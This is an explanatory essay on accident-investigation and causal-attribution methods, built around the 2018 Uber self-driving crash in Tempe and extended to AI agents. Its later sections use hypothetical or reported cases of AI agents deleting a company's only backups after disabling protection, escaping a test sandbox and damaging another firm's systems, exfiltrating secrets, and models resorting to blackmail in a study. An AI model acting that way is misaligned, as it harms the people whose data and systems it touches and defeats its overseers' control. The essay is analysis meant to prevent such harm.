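Rasmussen also had a theory about how the patterns in such maps arise. People at every level are under pressure to save money and effort, so they make small adjustments that seem reasonable to them, and over time the whole operation moves towards the limit of what is safe. Uber's switch to one operator per car fits this theory well. Uber had given operators a tablet that made logging events simpler, and putting one person in each car let it run more cars.

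Each arrow is a separate causal claim, and some have much better evidence than others. The simulations and the track test support the arrow from the disabled Volvo braking to Herzberg's death. The NTSB also named Arizona's weak oversight as a contributing factor, but acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured whether stricter state rules work. An application process might have made Uber write down a plan for inattentive operators, but we can only guess whether anyone would then have watched the video.

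### Asking why it seemed right at the time

Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to treating accidents as chains of failures. In her model, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), accidents happen when the controls meant to keep a system safe are inadequate. This can happen even when nothing breaks. Uber's braking delay, for example, worked as its engineers had designed it.

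A controller in STAMP can be a person, a team, a regulator or software. It acts on a process, receives feedback about it, and relies on a model of the process's current state. If the feedback is missing or misleading, the model becomes inaccurate, and the controller takes a wrong action that seems reasonable.

Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) is a procedure for finding the causes of an accident in design and management. The analyst gathers the basic facts, including the loss and the hazard that led to it, and then draws the control structure, which shows who was supposed to control what. For each controller, the analyst works out what it did or failed to do, what it believed, and why that belief was reasonable at the time. The analyst then looks for problems that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication, and plans improvements.

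An investigator applying this approach to Vasquez would start from her belief that the car could drive safely without her attention. She had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and that they get worse as it becomes more reliable. Little at work would have corrected her belief, since nobody was reviewing the video and the car gave no warning when it detected an emergency. This does not excuse breaking the phone rule, but it explains why dismissing her would not have made the next operator much safer.

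Uber's engineers believed that an operator would be watching the road during the one-second delay. They also had some reason to fear needless braking. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle had hit the Uber car from behind, although the NTSB's figures do not show how many of these followed a sudden stop. The managers who removed the second operator appear to have seen the job mainly as logging events. The NTSB points out that the second operator could also spot hazards, and that their presence reminded the driver to do the job properly.

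So the engineers relied on an attentive operator, while the managers removed something that helped keep operators attentive. The two decisions look more reasonable separately than together. An investigator using CAST would next ask whether the engineers had reconsidered the delay when the second seat became empty, and who was responsible for telling them about that change. OpenAI has not answered the same kind of question about the staff who advised in June 2026 that its test run did not need to stop.

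### Uses on software and AI

*The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026) is a CAST analysis of an error in Google Maps, presented at SREcon, a conference for engineers who keep large online services running. Google had imported city names from the US Census Bureau, which uses labels such as "Indianapolis city (balance)". The word "balance" then appeared beside some city names on the map, and users noticed before Google did.

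A conventional analysis had found two root causes. Google's checking tool could not detect wrong names, and its import policy did not tell staff which states to sample, and staff happened to check states without the problem. The obvious fixes were to flag odd characters such as brackets and to check prominent cities.

Barroso instead started with what each team believed. The team that imported the data thought its existing policy would catch any problem. This was reasonable, because errors in earlier datasets had been spread evenly, so a sample from anywhere would have revealed them. The team had also never imported city data from this source before. The engineers were slow to restore the old data because they did not think the problem was serious enough. They did not know how far it extended, and it was unclear whether they or the import team should act.

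These findings would help with the next unfamiliar dataset, while a filter for brackets would help only with brackets. But Barroso was arguing for CAST, and he overstates the contrast. He describes root cause analysis as looking only at technical matters, yet one of the two root causes in his example was a gap in policy. A good conventional analyst could have asked why the gap was there. The error was also in a data pipeline and didn't involve a decision by an AI model, so the lesson for AI developers is mostly about similar imports and checks that they depend on.

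System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies STAMP before anything has gone wrong. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tries it on the most advanced AI systems. The analyst decides which losses to prevent, draws the control structure, and examines how each control action could become unsafe. Someone might fail to take the action, take it when it causes harm, take it at the wrong moment, or continue it for too long or too short a time. The analyst then works out what could lead to each of these. For an AI company that uses an agent on its own code, one unsafe control action would be a safety team shutting the agent down too late after it tried to send secrets outside the company.

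These questions would have applied to Uber's braking, which came late and, in some emergencies, was missing by design. STPA analysts ask whether each control action could come late or not at all, so they would not have needed to foresee this crash. Mylius also cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers spent five months on the method part-time. They found defects, and doing the analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging, but it is a judgement about past incidents, and the engineers were studying reliability in conventional services. Mylius's own example is a hypothetical deployment, which can show that the method identifies plausible hazards but not that fixing them reduces accidents.

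Kroll and colleagues favour STAMP but list several things that may not carry over to AI. Engineers usually write down what a system should do, but AI developers mostly specify behaviour through examples, so an analyst may have no written rule to compare the behaviour with. Investigators could reconstruct the errors of Uber's software because its records contained the label and predicted path it had given Herzberg at each moment. A large language model does not keep such a clear record of how it interprets a situation.

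The paper raises two other concerns. Describing social harms such as discrimination in terms of hazards and controls may leave out much of what matters about them. A very detailed analysis can also persuade a company that its system is safe, even though the analysis covers only what the analyst chose to put in the diagram.

### Conditions that accidents do not explain

The most serious objection to all these methods is that latent conditions exist everywhere, including in organisations that have no accidents. Uber kept 40 test cars in Tempe, all with the same arrangements, and its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. The empty second seat therefore cannot explain why the crash happened on that night. That night differed from the others because a pedestrian was in the road while Vasquez was looking down.

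Investigators can reply that they want to prevent the next accident, so they need to know what makes accidents more frequent. They are right, but they then need evidence about frequency. Uber had used the cameras both before and after it removed the second operator. Comparing how often drivers looked away in each period would have given better evidence about the effect of removing the operator than any study of a single crash.

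One case can be enough to show that a missing barrier mattered, and the tests of the Volvo braking are the best example from Tempe. Evidence about something as broad as safety culture is much weaker. The NTSB called Uber's failings "a consequence of its inadequate safety culture", but if those failings are also the evidence for the bad culture, the explanation is circular. The NTSB also found that Uber enforced its drug-testing policy only occasionally. This is separate evidence, since drugs had nothing to do with how Vasquez drove. It makes the claim about culture more credible but doesn't show how much difference culture made.

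### Different analysts, different causes

The accident model an investigator uses also affects what they find. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel summarised this as "what you look for is what you find" in their 2009 study of eight accident investigation manuals. The highest level in the original HFACS is the organisation, so an HFACS analysis of Tempe would leave out Arizona and NHTSA. An AcciMap has two levels where they would fit. Later versions of HFACS for railways and mining add a level for outside factors, which fixes this omission.

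Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter (2012) applied AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP to the drowning of six students and their teacher in a New Zealand gorge, and the three methods gave significantly different results. Each may have correctly described part of what happened, but the differences are a problem if a company can choose the method that ends its inquiry where it would like.

Analysts using the same method disagree too. Olsen and Shorrock (2010) tested a version of HFACS adapted by the Australian military. Air traffic controllers coded incident reports, and agreement was low for both the detailed codes and the broader categories. Coders were also inconsistent with their own earlier answers. The original system's creators have reported good agreement in their studies, so training and the exact wording of the categories probably matter a lot. Anyone who wants to count causes across many AI incidents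 should have at least two people code a sample separately and publish how often they agreed.

### Hindsight

People who know an outcome find it more predictable than they would have beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read a short account of a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Another group was told that the Gurkhas had won and gave that outcome 38%, compared with 21% among those who did not know the result. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and the effect persisted.

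The same thing happens when people judge fault. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said it should. They told others that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, and 57% of this group found the city negligent.

The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that the sequence of events in the Tempe crash was "predictable except for the exact time and place". Fischhoff's results are a reason to be careful with such statements. CAST analysts try to guard against hindsight bias by reconstructing what people knew at the time. This should help, but the analysts also know the outcome, and Fischhoff's participants could not ignore it when he asked them to.

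Records made before the accident are a better safeguard. Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for pedestrians who cross the road away from crossings, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such people. The company therefore knew about this hazard but still tested software that did not account for it. Uber also had the 18 operators caught using phones on record before Vasquez's crash. Supervisors usually checked the video only after someone reported a problem, so they could not have known how many others there were, but they knew that the rule alone was not enough. An investigator can also look for the same warning signs on days without an accident. If the signs were common, it is easier to understand why people missed them on the day of the crash.

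### Where to stop

In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), Reason himself suggested that investigators may have come to focus too much on causes remote in time and place. He returned to the subject in a 1999 chapter, *Are We Casting the Net Too Widely in Our Search for the Factors Contributing to Errors and Accidents?* He argued that remote factors affect many organisations at once, so they cannot explain why one had an accident and another did not, and that managers have little power over them.

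Leveson and others who study whole systems would answer that the wide reach of remote factors is a reason to address them. A state rule covers more cars than a repair at Uber because it applies to every company testing in the state. Pennsylvania published testing guidance four months after Herzberg's death, and officials told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced the guidance. Regulators may also have the power to address causes that a company's managers cannot control.

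Both sides have a point, but neither gives investigators a natural place to stop. Every decision has earlier causes, so each investigation needs a stop rule, stated or not. Barroso lists several that analysts use without noticing. They stop at a familiar event or one they can do something about. They stop at a person, because it is hard to trace causes back through someone's mind. They also stop when the information runs out, or when they reach an answer that is convenient or politically acceptable.

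An investigator of the Tempe crash who stopped at the first familiar cause would find that the driver was looking at her phone. That explanation would seem complete because everyone understands distracted driving. The NTSB's statement of probable cause is close to this. It first lists Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because of her phone. The contributing factors follow, starting with Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, and ending with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's oversight. The evidence about what could have prevented the crash does not require that order. An attentive driver would probably have avoided it, but the car's factory braking system would have avoided it too, according to Volvo's simulation.

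If investigators stop at the last cause that someone knows how to fix, they arrive at Uber's engineering and supervision. By December 2018, Uber had put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that sounded a chime when a driver looked away for several seconds. It had also removed the braking delay and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. But what counts as fixable depends on how hard people have tried to fix it. Before the crash, Uber and Volvo regarded their braking systems as incompatible. Afterwards, Uber changed its radar frequency, and the companies agreed which system would have priority. An investigator in early 2018 might have accepted the conflict as unfixable and looked no further.

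If investigators trace causes back only as far as the reader can control them, the stopping point depends on the reader. For Uber's managers, it is inside the company, at the decision to use one operator and the absence of a safety division. State officials can go back to Arizona's lack of an application process, and federal officials to NHTSA's voluntary self-assessments. The NTSB's recommendations also covered these state and federal causes. Although the agency put the operator first when it stated the cause, it addressed only one of its six recommendations to Uber and the rest to NHTSA, Arizona and an association of state motor-vehicle officials.

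Prosecutors charged the operator, Vasquez, but not Uber. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to a neighbouring county. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The office did not explain further, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019), so outsiders cannot tell whether it thought the company had done nothing criminal or that the evidence was too weak. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, dates Vasquez's negligent homicide charge to September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

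Both stop rules came up in court, as reported in Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). The prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had made a crash a matter of time by sending her out without a second employee.

They also disagreed about what she had been looking at. Her lawyers said it was a messaging program for Uber employees, on a work phone on her knee, while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had earlier told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted this. If the lawyers were right, the distraction itself could be traced to how Uber communicated with people it had told to keep their eyes on the road. The streaming records confirm that the show was playing, but not which screen she was watching. No jury had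 to decide the question because she pleaded guilty.

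## How to tell when harm became unavoidable

Investigators can use a stop rule to choose which decisions to examine, but they can also look for the point of no return, the moment after which no available action could have prevented the harm. Every decision that could have prevented it came before then.

Roboticists have defined precisely when a collision becomes unavoidable. In *Inevitable collision states*, Fraichard and Asama define an inevitable collision state as one from which a robot will eventually hit something, whatever path it then follows. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of Steven LaValle's textbook on planning, gives the example of a robot travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall. Neither braking nor steering can prevent a collision. If the robot were moving slowly enough, it could stop from the same spot. The faster a robot moves, the larger the area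 around an obstacle in which it can no longer avoid a collision.

### Speed and stopping distance

Suppose that the child runs out from behind the parked vans 30 m ahead of the car, and the oncoming cyclist leaves no room to swerve. The car keeps its speed v for a reaction time t, then slows at a constant rate a. To stop, it needs a distance of:

v·t + v²/(2a)

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 8 metres per second squared, the results are:

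| Speed | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (34 mph) | 7.5 m | 14.1 m | 21.6 m | Stops with 8.4 m to spare |
| 18.3 m/s (41 mph) | 9.1 m | 20.9 m | 30 m | Just stops |
| 20 m/s (45 mph) | 10 m | 25 m | 35 m | Hits the child |

The highest safe speed is about 18.3 m/s, the solution of v/2 + v²/16 = 30. At 20 m/s, the collision is already inevitable when the child appears, so the choice of speed is the decision to examine.

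Nobody could see the child, so whoever chose the speed had to allow for what might be behind the vans. Fraichard and Asama apply their concept to this kind of problem by planning a robot's path through partly known surroundings so that the robot can always avoid an unexpected obstacle.

The answer depends heavily on the numbers in the formula. If rain halves the braking, the highest safe speed falls to 13.6 m/s. If the road is dry but the child steps out only 10 m ahead, it falls to 9.3 m/s. A car that reacted in 0.25 seconds could just stop in time from 20 m/s, so the company's choice of sensors and computers matters too. An investigator should take these values from the road and the car's records, because a convenient guess can wrongly place the point of no return before or after a decision.

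Braking may still prevent a serious injury when it is too late to prevent a collision. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes as hard as it can hits the child at about 9 m/s, while a car that doesn't brake hits the child at 20 m/s. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software first predicted a collision when the car was about 24 m from Herzberg. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needed about 25 m to stop, so braking alone probably would not have prevented the collision. But full braking might have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to somewhere between 10 and 20 mph. Uber had decided that the car should not brake hard only to make a crash less severe, which made sense only if severity did not matter.

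Inevitable collision states are much harder to find in real traffic, where a planner has to consider every way that everything could move. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most approximations either are too cautious or fail to guarantee safety. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues point out in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that a robot in a crowd would have to keep stopping if it avoided every such state. They instead estimate each state's probability of collision and let the robot accept some risk.

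### A formula for blame on the road

Mobileye, a driving-technology company, proposed a simpler rule that also determines who is at fault. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). No car can be guaranteed never to crash, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it. RSS is therefore meant to guarantee only that a car never causes a crash.

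For two cars in the same lane, the rear car must be able to stop even if the front car suddenly brakes hard. The safe distance between them is:

v·t + c·t²/2 + (v + c·t)²/(2a) − w²/(2b)

Here v is the rear car's speed and t its response time. In the worst case, the rear car is speeding up at rate c when the front car brakes, continues until it responds, and then brakes at a rate of at least a. The last term is the distance the front car covers while stopping from speed w at its hardest assumed braking, b. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. If the front car is standing still and the rear car isn't speeding up, the formula reduces to the ordinary stopping distance.

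Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with t = 0.5 s, c = 2 m/s², a = 6 m/s² and b = 8 m/s². The safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 m. When the gap falls below 22 m, the situation becomes dangerous. The rear car may then accelerate at no more than 2 m/s² for half a second, after which it must brake at 6 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The front car must not brake harder than 8 m/s². If they crash, whichever car broke its rule is responsible.

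A situation becomes dangerous before a crash becomes unavoidable, because the safe distance leaves enough room for the required response to prevent the crash. An investigator can therefore check the records to see whether the car made that response when required. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that if every road user follows the full set of rules, nobody crashes.

The rules also cover hidden people, and could excuse the car in the school-street example. A driver who assumed that a child was about to run out from behind every parked vehicle could hardly move, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let a car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not suddenly cut into its path. A car that passed the vans at 20 m/s might then have followed every rule, even though a slower car would have stopped. The assumptions can vary with location, so a regulator could require cars near schools to allow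 for a running child. But then the verdict on the crash depends on what someone earlier decided was reasonable to assume.

Some crashes have no clear culprit under RSS. For example, a car may be following another at a safe distance when the car in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the follower hits that vehicle. The follower was entitled to assume that the car in front was driving properly, and the car that swerved wasn't in the collision.

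### Objections to the formula

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found that the safe-distance formula can miss a collision that happens while both cars are braking, because it compares only where the cars stop. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s, which can brake at 9 m/s², is close behind a car travelling at 20 m/s, which can brake at only 3 m/s². If the rear car takes half a second to respond and does not accelerate in that time, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car would stop in less space. But it would hit the front car long before either stopped. The original proof assumed that the rear car had the weaker brakes, so this is a gap in the formula's coverage, not an error in the proof. Koopman and colleagues added a second calculation to cover this case.

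A safe following distance depends heavily on facts that a car may not know. In one calculation, two cars are travelling at 25 m/s and the front car can brake at 0.7 to 1 g, where 1 g is about 9.8 metres per second squared. If the rear car can brake at 0.6 to 1 g, it needs a gap of about 40 m. On ice, where it might brake at only 0.05 to 0.1 g, it needs 695 m. Drivers would not accept a gap that long on a dry road, but a car that keeps the dry-road gap and then meets ice can no longer avoid a crash if the front car brakes hard.

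Their answer is to divide driving conditions into many narrow categories and prove the rule safe within each. The uncertainty is then whether the car has picked the right category. For a street with parked cars, they suggest driving more slowly when children are nearby and very slowly when a ball rolls into the road. Intel, whose test cars used RSS, funded the work, so these criticisms came from people who wanted the rule to succeed.

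Later work has made the mathematics more secure. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a computer-checked proof that the rules for cars in line prevent collisions, within a model of how cars move. Hasuo's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that such rules are appealing because they turn safety into conditions that someone can check. But the checks need reliable timing. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) notes that once the model includes delays, the two cars can have different times for when the danger began. None of these proofs can establish how often the assumptions about brakes, friction and hidden pedestrians hold on real roads.

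### Dead ends in hospital records

In many systems the same action can lead to different results, so a state may make harm likely without making it certain. Researchers can use reinforcement learning to estimate how likely it is. They score harm as −1 and everything else as 0, and a program learns the total score to expect from each state if every later action is the best one possible. An expected score of −0.3 means that even the best actions leave a 30% chance of harm. An expected score of −1 marks a dead end, a state from which harm will follow whatever anyone does.

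Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, applied this to the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. They divided each stay into four-hour steps with 44 measurements and 25 possible treatments, combining five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. One neural network estimated the lowest achievable risk of death, and another estimated the best achievable chance of recovery. They tested both networks on 2,942 patients whose records they had left out of training.

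The system flagged as harmful more than 12% of the treatments that dying patients received 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. It also classified 2.7% of the patients who died as being in a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Because far more patients survived than died, even these low false-positive rates can make a large share of the flags wrong. If the 48-hour rates apply to the whole test group, the system flagged about eight of the 282 patients who died and about five of the 2,660 who survived, and those five cannot have been in a dead end.

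Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading a flag as a true dead end. They chose the thresholds that best separated the two groups, and for the network that estimated the risk of death, the threshold for the most serious flag was only 25%.

Cause and effect are also hard to establish, because nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared if given another drug four hours earlier. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients most aggressively, so the network could attribute harm to a treatment when the illness that prompted it was the cause. Fatemi and colleagues reply that 74 patients who died and 77 who survived had similar scores until the first flag, but the two groups may still have differed in ways that nobody recorded. The data also count some patients as dead from when staff disconnected life support. Those deaths may reflect a doctor's belief that recovery was impossible,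 which is what the study was trying to test.

### Restarting an agent's run

An AI agent is easier to study than a patient because an investigator can sometimes restore an earlier state and let the agent continue from there. Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a server, and the agent deletes the only backups of customers' data. The investigator restarts the agent 100 times from each of four points in the run and counts how often it deletes the backups.

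| Restart after the agent has | Restarts that end in deletion |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the request | 5% |
| 2. Listed the largest folders | 8% |
| 3. Concluded from its name that the backup folder is not needed | 60% |
| 4. Turned off the folder's protection against deletion | 95% |

The largest jump, 52 percentage points, comes at step 3, before the agent has changed anything on the server. With only 100 restarts at each point, the rise from 5% to 8% could easily be due to chance.

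Each step needs to be compared with the one before it, because a restart gives the agent a new chance at every later step. If the investigator restarts after step 1, the agent usually spares the backups, but this doesn't show that step 2 was the mistake, since the agent also gets a new chance at steps 3 and 4. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, deals with this by looking for the latest step at which deciding again still makes a detectable difference. In the example, that would be step 4, or the deletion itself if there were enough restarts to detect the last 5%. Shah's rule finds the last chance to change course, while the largest jump shows where the odds changed most.

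Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted 47 failed runs by a coding agent a total of 15,576 times to find each run's point of no return. They defined this as the earliest step after which they could be 95% confident that the chance of success stayed below 15%. They studied failures to fix software bugs, not harmful acts.

In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest fall in the chance of success came at or before the agent's first change to the code. In one run, the agent searched for a file and began to focus on the wrong part of the program. It succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from just before that search and in none of 32 from just after. Someone reading the log would probably have noticed the later bad edit rather than the search.

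Many runs had no such turning point. In 30 of the 47, no single step accounted for half of the loss. When Shen and colleagues simulated repeating their procedure, it correctly identified the step with the largest fall only 28% of the time. An investigator who insists on naming one turning point will often pick one of several steps that each accounted for a small part of the loss.

*Thought Branches* (2025) applied the same technique to blackmail, which four models sometimes resorted to in a fictional scenario. For each model, the researchers took 20 pieces of reasoning that had led to blackmail and generated 100 new continuations for every sentence.

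Restarting from points within a run cannot measure the effect of upstream decisions, because every restart has the same training, tools and permissions. In the backup example, these all contribute to the 5% risk that exists before the agent acts. To test one of them, the investigator has to change it and restart from the beginning. If an agent without permission to turn off the protection never deletes the backups, that permission was a but-for cause.

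The starting figure also shows when the log is the wrong place to look. The coding agent in Shen and colleagues' study failed all eight attempts at 28 of its 150 tasks. On such tasks, there may be no later step at which the agent lost its chance of success. The same may be true of the tasks that no model had solved before the July 2026 incident.

### What replay requires

A restart is informative only if the agent resumes from the same state. Shen and colleagues reran the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the computer environment and compared each result with the original. They could reconstruct only 74% of the runs they tried, because some programs print different values each time. *ReplayRCA* (2026) sets a similar test and also controls for luck. Its protocol replaces one action and lets the agent continue, then lets the agent continue from the same point with the original action. If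 the agent avoids the failure just as often with the original action, the replacement did not help.

The investigator also needs the same model, but the developer may withdraw it, as OpenAI did with the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. Shah points out that models running on a provider's servers can give different answers even on settings meant to remove randomness, so a single restart proves little.

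Agents that act on the outside world are even harder to rerun. Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools because real refunds or emails would have real effects each time the agent sent them. Nobody could restore Hugging Face's servers and hundreds of communicating agents to their state on 10 July and rerun the attack. An investigator could build a simulated copy, but the agents might behave differently if they noticed it was simulated.

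### Which actions were available

The 95% in the backup example means that this agent, left alone, would nearly always go on to delete the files. The harm was still avoidable, because the backups would have survived if a supervisor had stopped the agent after step 4. Replay normally estimates the risk of harm if the agent keeps behaving as it usually does, whereas a situation is an inevitable collision state or a dead end only if no action anyone could take would prevent the harm. A developer who confuses the two could call a harm inevitable when stopping the agent would have prevented it.

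The investigator should therefore test other actions from the same restored state, such as stopping, asking for help or starting again. *RESCUE* (2026) does this with robots, estimating the chance of success separately for each way of intervening. Shen and colleagues tested starting again in 30 of the failed runs. In each, they picked a point where this looked better than continuing, and they made 240 fresh attempts, limited to the steps that remained. The agent succeeded in 39% of them, compared with an estimated 26% if it had carried on.

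The number of steps the agent has left also matters. In the same study, 31% of all restarts ended because the agent ran out of steps. When the researchers gave ten of the runs a full allowance of steps at each restart, the largest fall moved by more than three steps in four of them. Part of what looked like a fatal mistake was therefore a shortage of steps, caused by a limit someone had set in advance.

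Stopping is not always safe. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) considers a rule under which a robot must never be moving when it collides with something. A robot could obey this rule by stopping in front of a moving vehicle that had no time to avoid it. Similarly, an agent that stops halfway through moving a database might leave customers unable to use it. An investigator should check what stopping would have caused before saying that the agent should have stopped.

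A supervisor can stop an agent in time only if a warning comes before the point of no return. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) tested whether alarms came early enough for a simulated robot arm doing household tasks. They restored saved states to find when the robot's chance of recovery fell to 10% or less and stayed there, then checked whether an alarm had sounded by then. A sensitive alarm gave warning in time for 88% of failures but also went off in 64% of successful runs. A stricter one cut false alarms to 14% of successful runs but caught only 33% of failures in time. The robot's own control model made all the recovery attempts, so a person might have been able to rescue a run after the measured point of no return.

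Asking for help counts as an available action only if someone would have answered in time. If the agent in the backup example had asked at three in the morning whether it could delete the folder, and the company had set it to proceed after ten minutes without a reply, the request would have changed nothing. The investigator would need to find out who was on call, what they would have learned from the message, and whether they had the authority to say no.

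## How to divide responsibility among several causes

An investigator who tests one change at a time can miss causes that matter only in combination. Suppose a company tests an agent in an environment that should keep it off the internet, but two engineers have each left a way out. One forgot to restrict a package server, and the other left a network port open. The agent tries to get out, succeeds, and damages another company's systems.

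The agent's attempt was a but-for cause, since there would have been no harm without it. Closing only route 1 or only route 2 would have changed nothing, because the other route would still have been open. By the but-for test, neither open route caused the harm, although closing both would have prevented it. Porter and colleagues use a looser definition, under which a cause is a necessary element of some sufficient set of conditions. This definition counts each open route as a cause, but it doesn't measure how much each one mattered.

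The but-for test works well when a harm requires several failures at once. If Volvo's simulation is right, Herzberg's death in Tempe required both an inattentive operator and a switched-off braking system, so each was a but-for cause. The test doesn't work when either of two failures would have been enough to cause the harm, a situation philosophers call overdetermination.

Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, planted faults, such as lost or delayed messages, in a simulation of agents that handle payments. In 70 episodes, either of two faults was enough to cause a financial loss. Repairing one fault at a time identified the cause in none of these episodes, while looking for the smallest set of faults to repair together identified it in all 70. The agents were fixed programs, not language models, so Sharma could rerun each episode exactly. OpenAI's repair in July 2026 failed for a similar reason,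 because it closed only the escape routes that staff knew about.

### Causal models and actual causes

Most formal work on this problem uses structural causal models. The analyst first chooses variables. In the escape example, A is 1 if the agent attempts to escape, R1 and R2 are 1 if the routes are open, and H is 1 if harm occurs. The analyst then writes an equation for how each variable depends on the others. H = 1 if A = 1 and at least one of R1 and R2 is 1. Facts outside the model, such as why the engineers were in a hurry, determine the values of A, R1 and R2. The analyst can find out what would have happened if someone had closed route 1 by setting R1 to 0, regardless of the outside facts, and recalculating H.

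Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used these models in *Causes and Explanations* to define an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event. Their definition has three conditions:

1. The supposed cause and the harm both happened.
2. The harm depends on the supposed cause, if not in the actual situation then in some permitted variation of it.
3. The supposed cause contains nothing superfluous. If the attempt is a cause, "the attempt and a typing error" is not.

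The difficulty is deciding which variations to permit. The original 2001 definition and its 2005 update let the analyst suppose, within limits, that other things had gone differently. If route 2 had been closed, the harm would have depended on route 1, so route 1 being open counts as a cause. Route 2 being open counts for the same reason.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) makes the second condition stricter by letting the analyst hold other variables only at the values they actually had. Under this version, the two open routes together are the cause, and each is part of it rather than a cause by itself.

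A voting example gives one reason to prefer the stricter version. If a candidate wins 17–2, the two people who voted for the loser intuitively didn't cause the victory. The earlier definitions give this result when there are only two candidates, but not when there is also a third who gets no votes. They let the analyst suppose that eight of the winner's supporters had voted for the third candidate, which would leave the winner ahead 9–8. If one of the loser's voters had also switched to the third candidate, there would have been a tie, so that person's actual vote counts as a cause of the victory. Halpern's revision avoids this result because it doesn't let the analyst assume the eight switches, which never happened.

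The definition also has to handle cases in which one sufficient cause takes effect before another. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, yet most people say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't. To get this answer, the analyst needs variables for whose rock hit the bottle. If the analyst removes Suzy's throw but holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, the bottle survives.

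If an agent could have escaped through either an open package server or an open port, and it used the server, then the open server is a cause of the escape and the open port is not. An investigator can establish this only if the logs show which route the agent took. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) describe a similar case, a trial in which two people fired at the victim and the side the bullet entered shows whose shot was fatal.

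### The degree of responsibility

These definitions only say whether something is a cause. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, added a number, the degree of responsibility:

1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the event became decisive. An event that is not a cause scores 0.

"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" gives the example of an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other people would have to switch before any one person's vote decided the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(5 + 1), or 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, and each of those voters has a degree of responsibility of 1.

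In the escape example, suppose the logs do not show which route the agent took, so the analyst uses the simple model:

| Event | Other changes needed | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts to escape | None | 1 |
| Route 1 is open | Close route 2 | 1/2 |
| Route 2 is open | Close route 1 | 1/2 |

If a third route had been open, each route would have scored 1/3. The score can also describe a success. If a company has three barriers and each would have stopped the agent by itself, each barrier scores 1/3 for keeping the agent in, and any two could fail without letting it out.

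The scores add up to 2 in the escape example and to 6 in the 6–5 election, so they are not shares of a fixed total. A person who casts the only vote in a 1–0 election scores 1, and so does each of the 100 winning voters in a 100–99 election, although the 100 voters might reasonably feel less responsible. Chockler and Halpern accept that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Their scores also leave out people's intentions and the alternatives they had, both of which matter for moral judgement.

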